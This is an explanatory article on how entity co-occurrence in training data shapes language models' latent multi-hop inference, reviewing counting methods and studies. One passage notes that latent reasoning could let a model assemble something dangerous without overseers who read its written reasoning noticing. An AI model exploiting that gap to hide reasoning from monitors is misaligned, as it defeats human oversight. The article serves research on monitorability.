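# How co-occurrence in training documents shapes the inferences language models make without writing them out

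## Documents, co-occurrence and inferences a model does not write out

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes how likely each possible continuation is. Developers set its billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, by training it on an enormous collection of documents, such as web pages, books, articles and computer code. This collection is called the training corpus. Once trained, a model can answer many factual questions without access to the corpus. It can also answer some questions that require combining two facts, sometimes without writing out the intermediate step.

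A model more readily makes an inference without writing it out when the people or things concerned appeared together in a training document. Researchers disagree about why. The model may recall what appeared together in its documents, or it may combine facts it learned in different places. It may also have learned general forms of inference from patterns that recur across many texts. Telling these explanations apart requires some knowledge of how training works and how researchers count names in a corpus of several trillion words.

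### How training ties names together

A model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. In pretraining, the long main stage of training, the network receives a block of text and predicts each token from the tokens before it. Zhao, Qu and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing The Impact of Sequence Composition on Language Model Pre-Training*, write the probability of a whole block as a product:

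P(block) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × P(x₃ | x₁, x₂) × …

Here x₁ is the first token, x₂ the second, and the vertical bar means "given". After each prediction step, an algorithm shifts every weight slightly in the direction that makes the actual text more probable. The learning rate sets the size of the shift.

Suppose a block contains the sentences "The choir closed the concert with Imagine. Yoko Ono watched from the front row." When the network predicts the name Yoko Ono, Imagine is already in its context, so the shift in the weights makes Ono more probable after Imagine. Now suppose that one block mentions Imagine and John Lennon, and another mentions Lennon and Ono. The first shift strengthens the link from the song to the singer and the second strengthens the link from the singer to his wife, but neither shift links Imagine directly to Ono. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from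 Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, offer this as a likely reason why facts in one document are easier to use together than facts in two. They add that Ono has to come after Imagine in the text. A network that has learned a fact in one direction often fails to produce it in the other, which researchers call the reversal curse.

*The Inductive Bias of In-Context Learning* (Levine, Wies and colleagues, 2021) proves that the limit on how strongly a network can relate two sentences is lower when they never share a training block. The paper measures this strength by separation rank, the smallest number of products needed to write the network's output as a sum in which each product has one factor that depends only on the first sentence and one that depends only on the second. A rank of one means that the output cannot reflect whether the two sentences fit together, and a high rank means that it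 can depend on their combination in intricate ways. For a network with L layers and width d, the logarithm of the rank can grow roughly as d × L when the sentences share a block. When they never do, the first can affect the second only through small changes to the weights, and with learning rate η the limit drops to roughly d × (L − ½ log₃(1/η)). At a learning rate of one in a million, the subtracted term is about six, so the network in effect has about six fewer layers for relating sentences that appeared in separate blocks.

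The proof covers a simplified network that lacks some standard components, and a loss of six layers is modest in a model with a hundred. Levine and colleagues suspect that the real loss is larger and grows with depth. In their experiment, a small model trained on Wikipedia answered fewer than 50 of 20,000 questions correctly. After 10 per cent more training, with related sentences grouped into the same block, it answered about 250 correctly, still only just over one per cent.

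For co-occurrence, the relevant unit of text is the training sequence, which is usually not a single document. *The Announcement Carries the Cue* (Freeburg, 2026) finds that developers trained four recent model families on sequences of at most 8,192 tokens for over 95 per cent of their pretraining tokens. *Moby-Dick* fills 35 sequences of that length, so a name that occurs only in its first chapter never shares a sequence with a name that occurs only in its last. Developers also pack several short documents into one sequence, with a marker between them. *Infini-gram* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2024) reports an average document length of 857 tokens in a collection of five trillion tokens. Unless developers also add a mask that separates the documents, the network predicts each token partly from any unrelated text that precedes it in the sequence.

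How much the mask matters is unsettled. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that it had limited impact in ordinary pretraining. Zhao and colleagues found a larger effect with sequences of 8,192 tokens, where their masked model answered 11 per cent of factual questions exactly right, compared with 8 per cent for the model that packed documents at random without a mask. Even without a mask, random packing should add noise more than lasting associations, because a document will rarely be placed next to the same unrelated document twice. Most research therefore counts co-occurrence, the mention of two entities in the same stretch of text, by document. The document is a convenient substitute for the sequence, but a less accurate one as documents get longer.

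### The spouse of the performer of Imagine

Researchers commonly write a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Imagine, performer, John Lennon) or (John Lennon, spouse, Yoko Ono). The object of the first triple is the subject of the second, so the two can be chained into a two-hop question: "Who is the spouse of the performer of Imagine?" *Hopping Too Late* (Biran, Gottesman and colleagues, 2024), the source of this example, calls Lennon the bridge entity because he links the two facts but does not appear in the question.

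When asked to name the spouse of the performer of Imagine, a model can first write that Lennon performed Imagine and that his spouse was Yoko Ono, and then give the name. These intermediate steps are called a chain of thought. If the model instead replies "Yoko Ono" immediately, it has made a latent inference, which means it completed the inference without writing the steps. This definition does not specify what happened inside the network.

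Latent inference matters for safety because one of the main ways to supervise a capable model is to read the reasoning it writes. If a model can put together the pieces of something dangerous without writing any of them down, an overseer reading the transcript gets no warning. Balesni and colleagues studied two-hop questions for this reason. If models could not make even such a small inference without writing it out, that would be some evidence that they also have to write out longer and more harmful reasoning.

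What a model could have picked up about Imagine, Lennon and Ono depends on its documents. Here is an invented corpus of six:

| Document | Text |
|---|---|
| Encyclopedia entry | Imagine is a song by John Lennon. He recorded it in 1971. |
| Biography | John Lennon married Yoko Ono in 1969. Imagine came out two years later. |
| Concert review | The choir closed the concert with Imagine. Yoko Ono watched from the front row. |
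| Magazine feature | Lennon and Ono spent their honeymoon in bed in Amsterdam. Reporters filled the hotel room. |
| Memoir | John Lennon wrote Imagine at a piano. His wife watched him. |
| Exhibition notice | Imagine a queue around the block. Yoko Ono's new show opened on Friday. |

A careful reader, who knows that "his wife" is Ono and that the exhibition notice has nothing to do with the song, would count the pairs like this:

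| Pair | Documents that mention both | Sentences that mention both |
|---|---|---|
| Imagine–Lennon | 3 | 3 |
| Lennon–Ono | 3 | 3 |
| Imagine–Ono | 3 | 0 |

All three pairs have the same count when we count by document. When we count by sentence, Imagine and Ono, the pair that matters most for a shortcut, never appear together. Both counts are correct, but the document count is closer to what training works on, because the network predicts from everything earlier in the sequence and can link Imagine to Ono across a full stop. However, the document count ignores order. The concert review trains the network to expect Ono after Imagine, while the biography names Ono first and trains it to expect Imagine after Ono.

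If the three documents that mention both the song and Ono (the biography, the review and the memoir) were deleted, the encyclopedia entry would still name the performer of Imagine, and the magazine feature, a separate document, would still imply that Lennon and Ono were married. A model trained on the remaining documents could still answer the question, but it could no longer rely on Imagine and Ono appearing in the same document. Experimenters deliberately create this situation when they teach models separated facts.

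### Four routes to the same answer

A model that answers "Yoko Ono" may have reached that answer in any of four ways. It may have memorized the question and its answer, say from a page of pub-quiz trivia. It may have used a shortcut, which is a learned link from the first entity (Imagine) directly to the last (Ono), without using Lennon. It may have guessed based on frequency, if Ono is the name that most often follows mentions of musicians' spouses. Or it may have composed the two facts, retrieving Lennon from the first and then using Lennon to retrieve Ono from the second.

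Biran and colleagues try to weed out the shortcut and the guess by cutting words from the prompt. If a model still completes "The spouse of Imagine is" with Ono, it did not need to be told that the question concerned a performer. If it completes "The spouse of the performer is" with Ono, it did not need the song. The routes should behave roughly as follows:

| Route | "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is" | "The spouse of Imagine is" | "The spouse of the performer is" |
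|---|---|---|---|
| Memorized question and answer | Yoko Ono | something else | something else |
| Shortcut from Imagine to Ono | Yoko Ono | Yoko Ono | something else |
| Guess from what is common | Yoko Ono | Yoko Ono | Yoko Ono |
| Composition | Yoko Ono | something else | something else |

An accuracy score records only the first column of answers, which is the same in every row. Training does not favour one route over another either, because, as Balesni and colleagues point out, the usual training objective rewards the right final token whether it came from memorization or two-hop reasoning.

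The shortened prompts help, but memorization and composition still have identical rows. The test can also misclassify cases in both directions. Given "the spouse of Imagine", a model might infer that the singer is meant and compose its way to Ono, and the test would wrongly exclude that case as a shortcut. A shortcut that fires only when Imagine, "performer" and "spouse" all appear would pass. The filter removed between 10 and 14 per cent of the 82,020 two-hop questions that Biran and colleagues built, depending on the model.

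In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024) searched Dolma, a public corpus, for documents containing both the celebrity and the answer from each question in an older two-hop set. They found at least one such document for 85 per cent of the questions. A shortcut was therefore available for those questions, though this doesn't show that any model used it. They also built a new test set, removing every question whose first entity and answer shared a document, along with questions that a model could guess. They then scored models only on questions where the model got both single facts right. The success rate was about a third of that on a matched set without these precautions. Some of the difference may arise because pairs that never share a document tend to be obscure, and obscure facts may be harder to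 combine. Even so, raw accuracy on ordinary two-hop questions is weak evidence that a model is composing facts.

### Counting pairs in trillions of tokens

Six documents take a minute to count by hand. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes an openly released model pretrained on 5.9 trillion tokens, and at that scale every counting method makes mistakes that a careful reader would not.

The simplest method is to search for exact strings of text. Infini-gram, a search engine built by Liu and colleagues, does this with a suffix array, which lists every position in the corpus, sorted alphabetically by the text that runs from that position to the end. For the string "aabaca", the sorted endings are a, aabaca, abaca, aca, baca and ca. The four endings that begin with "a" are next to each other, one for each "a" in the string. To count a phrase, the program therefore only needs to find the first and last endings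 that begin with it. It does this by repeatedly halving the list, which takes around forty halvings for 1.4 trillion tokens. Liu and colleagues report an average of under 20 milliseconds per count. The same index can return documents that contain both of two phrases, such as "Imagine" and "Yoko Ono".

This speed has conditions attached. *Counting Clues* (2025), which used infini-gram to count how often diagnoses appear near medical concepts, lists several:

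- The engine matches tokens, so a capital letter or a leading space changes the count.
- It finds two phrases together only if they lie within 1,000 tokens of each other, which is neither a document nor a training sequence.
- When either phrase occurs more than 500,000 times the joint count becomes an estimate, and a word as ordinary as "Imagine" almost certainly passes that mark.
- A query can join at most four alternative names with "or".

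A more serious problem is that a string search matches words, not the people or things they refer to. In the invented corpus, a search for "John Lennon" and "Yoko Ono" finds only the biography, while the reader found three documents. It misses the magazine feature, which uses surnames, and the memoir, which says "his wife". A search for "Imagine" and "Yoko Ono" returns three documents, the same total as the reader's, but only because two errors cancel out. It includes the exhibition notice, where "Imagine" is a verb, and misses the memoir.

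Adding an entity's other names to a search appears to make the results less accurate. Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025), in *LMEnt*, compared ways of finding the Wikipedia passages that mention a given entity. "Buffalo", for example, can mean a city in New York, its football team or an animal. When they ran a case-sensitive search for an entity's main name, 84 per cent of the retrieved passages were about the right entity at the greatest depth they tested. When they added aliases and ignored case, the figure fell to 27 per cent. The alias "Ono" would cause the same problem in a search for Yoko Ono, since it is a common Japanese surname.

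Entity linking addresses the ambiguity by using the context of each mention to assign it to a database entry, so that "Lennon" in the magazine feature and "John Lennon" in the biography get the same label. For *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2023) ran an entity-linking program over 2.1 terabytes of text, which took about three weeks on a machine with 128 processor cores. They stored a list of the documents that mention each entity. The co-occurrence count for a pair of entities is the number of documents on both lists.

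Linking names to entities doesn't resolve pronouns, so Gottesman and colleagues added coreference resolution, which groups "he", "the team" or "his wife" with the name each stands for. They also used Wikipedia's hyperlinks. At least 97 per cent of the passages their method retrieved were correct matches. That figure doesn't account for passages the method missed, and the language model that judged the matches had difficulty with passages that contained only indirect mentions. Labelling 3.6 billion tokens took five days on eight high-end graphics processors. At that rate, labelling the Olmo 3 corpus would take about 22 years on the same processors, and most of the web lacks hyperlinks as orderly as Wikipedia's.

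Even a perfect count of mentions would not show what the documents state. The concert review mentions Imagine and Ono but contains nothing about a marriage. Kandpal and colleagues read 300 documents that their program had matched to trivia questions. A third contained enough to answer the question, another 27 per cent held something relevant, and 40 per cent held nothing of use. In *Beyond Math and Code*, Fan, Hao and colleagues (2026) took 700 sentences that models had written in answer to questions, extracted a subject and an object from each, and counted how often the two appeared together in Wikipedia. Of the sentences with a count of zero, 24 per cent were true, compared with 81 per cent of those with a count of 20 or more. The count therefore helps predict whether a sentence is true, but it misses many errors because it ignores the relation between subject and object. "Lennon was Ono's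 brother" would get the same count as "Lennon was Ono's husband". Influence functions, which estimate how an output would change without a given training example, are meant to measure a document's effect instead of its contents.

How much these errors matter depends on the claim. A noisy count is good enough to show that accuracy rises with co-occurrence, because errors scattered over thousands of questions mostly blur the trend. But to show that a model composed two facts, a study needs a true count of zero for the first entity and the answer, and a single missed document can undermine the result. The pipeline of Kandpal and colleagues can't be used for this because they dropped every question with a count of zero, reasonably assuming that the linker had probably made a mistake. Yang and colleagues needed those questions, so they accepted false matches in order to miss fewer real ones. They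 searched about 4.8 billion documents for every known alias of both entities and discarded a question if they found any match, even a spurious one. They then repeated the check with Google Search to cover the wider web. Each false match removes only one usable question from such a study, but the search would still miss a memoir that calls Ono "his wife" and never names her.

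## The view that models infer what their documents mention together

The simplest explanation of latent inference is that a model gives the answer its training documents most often mention alongside the things in the question. The strongest version of this view covers inference as well as recall. It holds that a model completes "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is" with Yoko Ono by taking a shortcut from Imagine to Ono, learned from the many documents that mention both.

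As a rough formula:

chance of a correct answer ≈ f(number of documents that mention both the question's entity and the answer)

The function f starts near chance and rises with the pair count, more steeply for larger models. For a given pair count, the number of documents that mention only one of the two should make no difference.

This explanation requires nothing beyond ordinary next-token training, and it fits Yang and colleagues' finding that such a shortcut was available for most questions in an older two-hop dataset. If it were true, a developer could predict a model's unwritten inferences by counting how often its training documents mention two things together. But nearly all the evidence for it comes from questions about single facts, such as a poet's birthplace. A document that mentions both the poet and the city often states the answer, so these questions test recall, and they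 are evidence about inference only if inference works the same way.

### Trivia questions and multiplication

Two studies from 2022 tested the idea on models with public training data. Kandpal and colleagues took trivia questions such as "In what city was the poet Dante born?" and counted the training documents that mention both the subject of the question and its answer, in this case Dante and Florence. They gave each model four solved examples and no reference text. The largest BLOOM model, with 176 billion weights, answered 25 per cent of questions correctly when about ten documents mentioned both, and more than 55 per cent when about 10,000 did. Accuracy rose by roughly ten percentage points for every tenfold increase in documents, so going from ten documents to twenty would add only about three points.

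Accuracy also depended on model size. On questions with more than 100,000 relevant documents, the largest BLOOM model was over four times as accurate as the smallest, which has 560 million weights.

Arithmetic is a better test of inference, because a model that has learned to multiply can work out products that it never saw. Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, asked GPT-J, an open model with six billion weights, questions such as "What is 23 times 18?" They counted how often each number occurs in the Pile, the 800-gigabyte collection that GPT-J learned from. They also counted how often two numbers occur within five words of each other. Their main measure is the performance gap, which is accuracy on the most frequent tenth of items minus accuracy on the least frequent tenth. These are the results when the prompt contained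 two solved examples:

| Task | Overall accuracy | Gap by frequency of first number | Gap by frequency of both numbers together | Gap by frequency of first number with the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplication | 35.9% | 77.6 points | 79.3 points | 89.9 points |
| Addition | 88.2% | 16.8 points | 21.7 points | 21.9 points |

GPT-J was over 20 points more accurate when multiplying by 24 than by 23, although even the rarer numbers in the study occur millions of times in the Pile. In a harder version of the addition task, "#" replaced the word "plus", so the model had to infer the operation from the examples. Going from two examples to sixteen raised accuracy from 7.8 to 26.2 per cent, mainly on sums whose first number and answer often appear together. The accuracy gap between those sums and ones whose first number and answer rarely appear together grew from 28.3 to 49.9 points.

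These results are weaker evidence for the co-occurrence view than they first seem. The frequency of a single number predicts success almost as well as the frequency of a pair. Frequent numbers also tend to be small or round, and multiplying by 10 is easier than multiplying by 87 regardless of what a person has read. The performance gap could reflect how common a number is, how easy it is to multiply, or both, and Razeghi and colleagues make no causal claim.

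Razeghi and colleagues found an exception when GPT-J converted decades to years. With eight examples, its accuracy reached 99.6 per cent and the gap disappeared. The conversion only requires adding a zero, and they think the model probably generalized, though they acknowledge that they may have counted the wrong thing. If they are right, a model's accuracy can stop depending on frequency when the rule is simple enough.

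### Counts by chunk, by sentence and by language

Later studies counted more carefully, and most of them trained their own models or used models with saved checkpoints. Gottesman and colleagues trained twelve models, the largest with a billion weights, on the Wikipedia text they had labelled with entities. They counted the chunks (their word for training sequences) that mention both the subject and the answer. Each chunk holds text from only one document. They then asked questions from PopQA, a set that covers both famous and obscure entities:

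| Model | Correct on all PopQA questions | Correct where subject and answer often co-occur |
|---|---|---|
| LMEnt (Gottesman and colleagues) | 7.4% | 66% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 8.7% | 67% |
| OLMo-1B | 10.4% | 66% |
| OLMo-2-1B | 13.9% | 74% |
| SmolLM-1.7B | 14.9% | 73% |

The LMEnt models were trained on less than a twentieth as much text as Pythia and OLMo-1B, but did about as well on frequent entity pairs. Larger LMEnt models did better than smaller ones on facts whose entities appeared together in at least 100 chunks, but size made little difference for rarer facts.

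Frequency only partly determined what a model retained. Gottesman and colleagues tested the billion-weight model every 20,000 training steps and counted how often each pair of entities had appeared together between tests. The model forgot 5.2 per cent of the facts whose entities had appeared together more than 1,000 times in an interval, and learned 8 per cent of those whose entities had appeared together only one to ten times. How the text refers to the entities may explain part of this. Among the most frequent facts, those the model answered correctly had more often appeared with both entities named, rather than referred to as "he" or "the 47th president".

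The strength of an association also affected how easily a prompt could override it. Gottesman and colleagues gave the model prompts that began with a false statement, such as "The capital of France is Rome. The capital of France is", and checked whether it continued with "Rome". It repeated the false answer most often when the subject and the true answer had rarely appeared together in training.

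A stricter count requires both entities to be in one sentence. Christoph, Ploner and colleagues (2025), in *From Data to Knowledge*, used this method on Wikipedia and trained eight models with four different architectures. They tested them on BEAR, a multiple-choice set in which a model scores a sentence for each candidate answer and the most probable sentence wins. For facts whose entities shared at least 1,024 sentences, accuracy ranged from 79 to 89 per cent. For all other facts, it ranged from 26 to 33 per cent. Christoph and colleagues also fitted a curve for the chance of a correct answer after x joint sentences:

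F(x) = 1 − 0.88 / (1 + x)^α

The exponent α measures how efficiently a model learns from repetition. For the best model, α is 0.12, and the curve gives a 34 per cent chance of a correct answer after ten sentences, 49 per cent after 100 and 62 per cent after 1,000. It still gives 12 per cent at zero sentences, perhaps because the search missed some mentions or because the models made what Christoph and colleagues call educated guesses from other facts.

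In *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) followed 1,197 facts in twelve languages through the training of OLMo-7B. The correlation between the logarithm of the document count and the proportion of facts recalled was 0.95 at 30,000 steps and 0.93 at 400,000. Accuracy in English reached about 80 per cent by 50,000 steps and barely rose afterwards.

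The high correlation holds for averages, but document counts predict the recall of single facts much less reliably. For each language, Liu and colleagues looked for the best cut-off, predicting that the model would recall facts with counts above it and fail on those below. In English the best cut-off was 108 documents, which classified 82 per cent of facts correctly. The model recalled about 80 per cent of the English facts, so predicting success every time would have done nearly as well. In Spanish the best cut-off classified only 60 per cent correctly.

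The model also recalled many facts in languages whose documents rarely mention them. In Greek, for example, it recalled 190 facts below the cut-off. Liu and colleagues attribute most such cases to transfer from English, where the same facts are usually common. This is consistent with the co-occurrence view if an entity's mentions are counted in every language and under every name. *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2026) supports counting by entity. In Pythia-12B, accuracy rose with the frequency of the exact name in the question, but it was more closely related to the entity's frequency under all its names.

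The pattern also appears in newer and larger models, although studies of these usually have to estimate frequency from sources other than the training data. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, checked over 8,900 scholarly references produced by 38 models. Model size and the prominence of the topic in training data together explained 60 per cent of the variation in quality across 16 of these models. *Beyond Questions* (2026) grouped entities by the number of statements about them in the database Wikidata. GPT-5.4 recalled 24 per cent of the facts tested about the least prominent group and 39 per cent about the most prominent. Llama 4 Scout recalled between 6 and 8 per cent in every group, so prominence doesn't help every model equally.

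### A linear map from subject to object

All of these studies compare counts with answers. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, compared counts with the structure inside the network. At each layer, a model holds a long list of numbers for every token, called a hidden state. When the prompt is "Miles Davis plays the", the hidden state at "Davis" in a middle layer carries information about the musician. The hidden state at "the" in the last layer determines the next word, "trumpet". The computation between the two is complicated, but for some relations a very simple formula approximates it:

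o ≈ W s + b

Here, s is the subject's hidden state, o is the final hidden state that produces the object, W is a matrix and b is a fixed list of numbers. A relation has a linear relational representation if a single W and b work for nearly all its subjects. For example, the W and b that map Miles Davis to the trumpet must also map Cat Stevens to the guitar.

To find W, Merullo and colleagues took eight examples of a relation and calculated how much o changes when each number in s changes slightly. This gives a matrix of slopes for each example, and W is the average of these matrices. They calculated b by averaging what remained of o after subtracting the part the slopes account for. Because this method underestimates the slopes, they scaled W up by a factor chosen separately for each relation.

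They first scored the formula on faithfulness, which is how often it yields the same word as the model. This score can be misleadingly high if the model gives nearly every subject the same answer, so they relied mostly on a second score, causality. To measure causality, they used the formula to edit the hidden state for Miles Davis so that the model should say "guitar", and checked whether it did.

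Merullo and colleagues applied this to about two dozen relations, such as a country's largest city or a company's chief executive, in GPT-J and two sizes of OLMo. For the OLMo models, they reconstructed the training batches and counted a pair only when both names appeared in the same training sequence. These counts had a correlation of 0.99 with ordinary document counts, so counting by document probably loses little accuracy for facts like these.

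A relation's causality score had a correlation of 0.82 with its average pair count, compared with 0.66 for the subject's count and 0.59 for the object's. Causality was consistently over 0.9, which Merullo and colleagues treat as nearly perfect, once the average pair count passed about 1,000 joint appearances for OLMo-7B, 2,000 for GPT-J and 4,000 for OLMo-1B. This held whether a model reached the threshold early or late in training.

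The threshold is an average over all the pairs in a relation, so it doesn't show whether a model can recall a particular fact. Recall also doesn't require a linear map. OLMo-7B named a star's constellation correctly 84 per cent of the time after five examples, even though the causality score was only 44 per cent. The stars and constellations in that test appeared together about 21 times on average, far below 1,000. Models evidently have other ways to retrieve facts, some of which work with few joint mentions.

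If frequent pairs produce a linear map, it might be possible to estimate their count from the map. This would be useful for models whose developers publish the weights but not the training data. Merullo and colleagues trained a statistical model to estimate counts from the faithfulness and causality scores, along with the language model's accuracy and confidence. They tested it on relations left out of its training and counted an estimate as correct if it was within a factor of ten of the true count. About 70 per cent of the estimates of how often an object appears were correct, some 30 percentage points more than with accuracy and confidence alone. The estimates for pairs were barely better than guessing the average every time.

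They also trained the estimator on one language model and applied it to another:

| Estimated count | Language model tested | Using the linear map | Guessing the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object | GPT-J | 65% | 31% |
| Object | OLMo-7B | 49% | 41% |
| Subject and object together | GPT-J | 76% | 57% |
| Subject and object together | OLMo-7B | 68% | 67% |

The pair estimates look more accurate only because most pair counts in the test are close to the average, so guessing the average works well. Individual estimates for objects can also be far off. The method estimated that Princess Diana appears 5,826 times in GPT-J's training data when it used the fact that she is Prince William's mother, but only 131 times when it used the fact that she is Prince Harry's. The true count is 27,094.

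This is a serious limitation for anyone hoping to forecast a closed model's inferences. The co-occurrence view holds that those inferences depend on the pair count, which the method can hardly recover.

It is also unclear what the linear map reveals about a relation. In *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026) tried to predict which relations would have a faithful map without using the relation itself. They gave OLMo-3-7B neutral prompts such as "France is known for" and estimated from the subject's hidden state which words the model was likely to produce. They then checked how highly these estimates ranked the model's answer to the actual question. Across 28 relations, this ranking correlated with faithfulness at 0.74.

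Rohweder and colleagues conclude that a linear map works largely because the answer is already prominent in the model's representation of the subject. This roughly fits the co-occurrence view, since a country and its capital often appear together, while most people appear in print without their fathers. In their tests, the map matched the model's answer 87.5 per cent of the time for capitals and 7.5 per cent for fathers. But prominence is not a measure of how often two names appear together, and a strong link between prominence and linear structure does not establish that co-occurrence produced either.

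### Popular, guessable or easy

The main objection to all of this evidence is that pair counts correlate with many other things. Writers often mention famous people and places, both together and apart. Kandpal and colleagues compared pair counts across five training collections and found rank correlations between 0.87 and 0.97. A pair count therefore largely measures how much people write about something, and well-known facts could be easy for a model because of any other feature they share.

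Popularity is the easiest of these to check, because researchers can count each entity separately. In Kandpal and colleagues' data, accuracy rose with the number of documents that mentioned the question's entity, the number that mentioned the answer, and the number that mentioned both. Among questions with fewer than five documents that mentioned both, neither of the first two counts predicted accuracy. This suggests that popularity helps mainly because popular entities appear together more often. However, models got few of these questions right, so there was little variation in accuracy for any count to predict.

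Gottesman and colleagues found that the pair count had a stronger relationship with accuracy than any of four measures of popularity, including Wikipedia page views. Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *Popular but Wrong*, went further by calculating how strongly each measure relates to accuracy while holding the others fixed. They asked six models who directed a film, who performed a song and where a basketball player was born. Co-occurrence again had the strongest relationship with accuracy. But they couldn't see the models' training data, so they measured popularity by the number of Wikipedia language editions that cover an entity. If that is a poor measure of popularity in the training data, holding it fixed removes only part of popularity's influence.

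Kandpal and colleagues used human answers to the same kind of question to test whether questions about rare facts are harder. People did best on the rarest facts. But they had the relevant passage in front of them, so the results show that the questions were not harder to understand, but not whether the answers were harder to guess.

Guessing is the hardest alternative to rule out. A model may correctly name a person's native language because the surname sounds French, or a continent because there are only a few. Liu and colleagues found that the rare facts recalled outside English were concentrated in relations with few possible answers, such as continent and religion. They interpret this as transfer between languages, but lucky guesses would produce a similar pattern.

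*Under the Influence* (2026) reports that models answer some BEAR questions through prior bias, for instance when one candidate answer is common in the corpus and the others never appear. For 77 per cent of the 7,731 BEAR facts, no sentence in a general corpus of 5.6 billion tokens contained both entities. In Wikipedia the figure was 24 per cent. The study therefore kept only facts with at least ten sentences containing both entities, which left 601 for the general corpus and 3,221 for Wikipedia. The remaining facts are more likely to have been learnable from the text, but a frequent fact can still be easy to guess. *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut* (2025) found that popularity itself indicates the answer in some comparison questions.

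Rohweder and colleagues measured guessability more directly. They recorded how probable each answer was after ten generic openings that did not mention the subject, and found that this did not predict how well the linear map worked. Their main correlation was still 0.78 after they adjusted for guessability and for how many subjects share each answer. These results suggest that guessing doesn't explain the findings about linear maps, but they don't show how much of the link between pair counts and accuracy comes from guessing. A good test would drop the subject from each question, as Biran and colleagues did with two-hop prompts, and keep only the facts that a model then gets wrong.

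Wrong answers offer some evidence that is less open to these objections. If association drives a model's answers, the model should sometimes give a wrong answer that is strongly associated with the question. Ni and colleagues found that between 20 and 40 per cent of wrong answers appeared with the question's entity more often than the right answer did. A model might name a film's producer instead of its director, for example. It is hard to see why an easy question would produce that mistake. But a larger share of wrong answers, roughly 40 to 70 per cent, were more popular than the right one, so models seem to favour famous names in general at least as often as associated ones.

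Statistical controls can't settle whether co-occurrence causes recall, because common and rare facts may always differ in some other way that the controls miss. A more direct test is to change the documents and train again. Kandpal and colleagues and *Rewriting History* (2025) both did this and found effects on recall.

Even a firm causal link would not prove the claim about inference, because documents that mention a subject and its object together usually state the fact. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) gives one reason to doubt that inference depends on the pair alone. It finds that the arrangement of related words inside a model survives large changes to their co-occurrence statistics, because many other words also help to determine it. A model might therefore relate two entities correctly even if hardly any document mentions both.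 In its strongest form, the co-occurrence view predicts that a model can only guess correctly by luck when no document mentions both. Yet the models that Yang and colleagues tested got some two-hop questions right in the set built to exclude shared documents and guesses.

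## The view that models combine facts they learned apart

Such successes are what one would expect if models combine facts that they learned from different documents. In the Imagine example, such a model would reach Ono by way of Lennon. As a rough formula:

chance of a correct answer ≈ P(first fact) × P(second fact) × c

The first two terms are the chances that the model can recall each fact on its own, and c is the chance that it combines two facts it knows. The strongest form of the view is that c is well above zero for ordinary facts learned in pretraining, rises as models improve, and does not depend on any document mentioning both Imagine and Ono. Co-occurrence would then matter only for learning the individual facts.

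If c is high, a count of pairs will badly underestimate what a model can infer. Suppose a model knows ten facts about every entity, each linking it to a different entity. Then ten entities are one hop from the song "Imagine", 100 are two hops away and 1,000 are three hops away, and many of the distant ones will never appear in the same document as the song.

Experiments with synthetic facts, like those of Balesni and colleagues, or with hints scattered across many documents allow tighter control. But only tests on facts from ordinary pretraining can show how often models combine what they learn from natural text.

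### The compositionality gap

In 2023, Ofir Press and colleagues took the two-hop questions for which a model could answer both single-hop questions, and called the share it still got wrong the compositionality gap. In the formula above, the gap is 1 − c. As models grew, they improved faster on the single facts than on the combinations, so the gap did not shrink. This counts against the view that models combine facts they learned apart, since it suggests that larger models knew more but were no better at joining what they knew. However, *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) notes that the failures vary between domains and settings.

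The questions also made shortcuts easy. They are the older set in which Yang and colleagues found shared documents for most questions. Many asked for something like the capital or currency of a celebrity's country. All 468 questions about capitals had at least one document mentioning both the celebrity and the answer, compared with 21 per cent of those that asked for the country's name in Urdu.

An earlier study by the same group, Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, looked for the bridge entity inside the network. It used 45,595 prompts of 52 kinds, such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", where the bridge is Stevie Wonder. The models were three sizes of LLaMA-2, an open family from Meta. To see whether a model had identified Wonder, the researchers took the hidden state at the end of "Superstition"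 in one layer and passed it straight to the final step, which turns hidden states into word probabilities:

recall of the bridge = log P(first token of "Stevie Wonder" | hidden state at this layer)

They then changed either the song ("the singer of 'Thriller'") or the relation ("a plagiarist of 'Superstition'") so that the description no longer fitted Wonder. If the model performs the first hop, recall of Wonder should be higher with the original wording.

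For the second hop, they nudged the hidden state in whichever direction raised recall of Wonder fastest. They checked whether this brought the model's predictions closer to the ones it makes for "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". These are the shares of prompts that passed each test, at the layer where the effect was strongest:

| Test | By chance | 7 billion weights | 13 billion | 70 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
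| First hop, song changed | 50% | 71% | 72% | 78% |
| First hop, relation changed | 50% | 63% | 64% | 76% |
| Second hop | 50% | 64% | 65% | 61% |

The first row is weaker evidence than it looks, because "Superstition" could make the model recall Wonder whatever the relation. The second row keeps the song the same, and there is still an effect. Larger models did better on the first hop but not on the second, which may be why the compositionality gap persisted as models grew.

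In the smallest model, both hops succeeded together for 46 per cent of prompts when the song changed and 38 per cent when the relation changed, compared with 25 per cent by chance. The figure was much higher for some kinds of question, reaching 82 per cent in the middle-sized model for prompts like "The national anthem of the country led by president Lazarus Chakwera is named". The nudge shows that a model can use the bridge when something strengthens it, but not that the model relied on the bridge for its own answer. The study also did not exclude shortcuts.

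### Questions built to exclude shortcuts

Yang and colleagues designed the later dataset, SOCRATES, to rule out other ways of reaching the answer. They began with pairs of facts from Wikidata in which each fact is well known but the combination is not. They left out combinations that writers naturally make, such as a novel, its main character and that character's creator.

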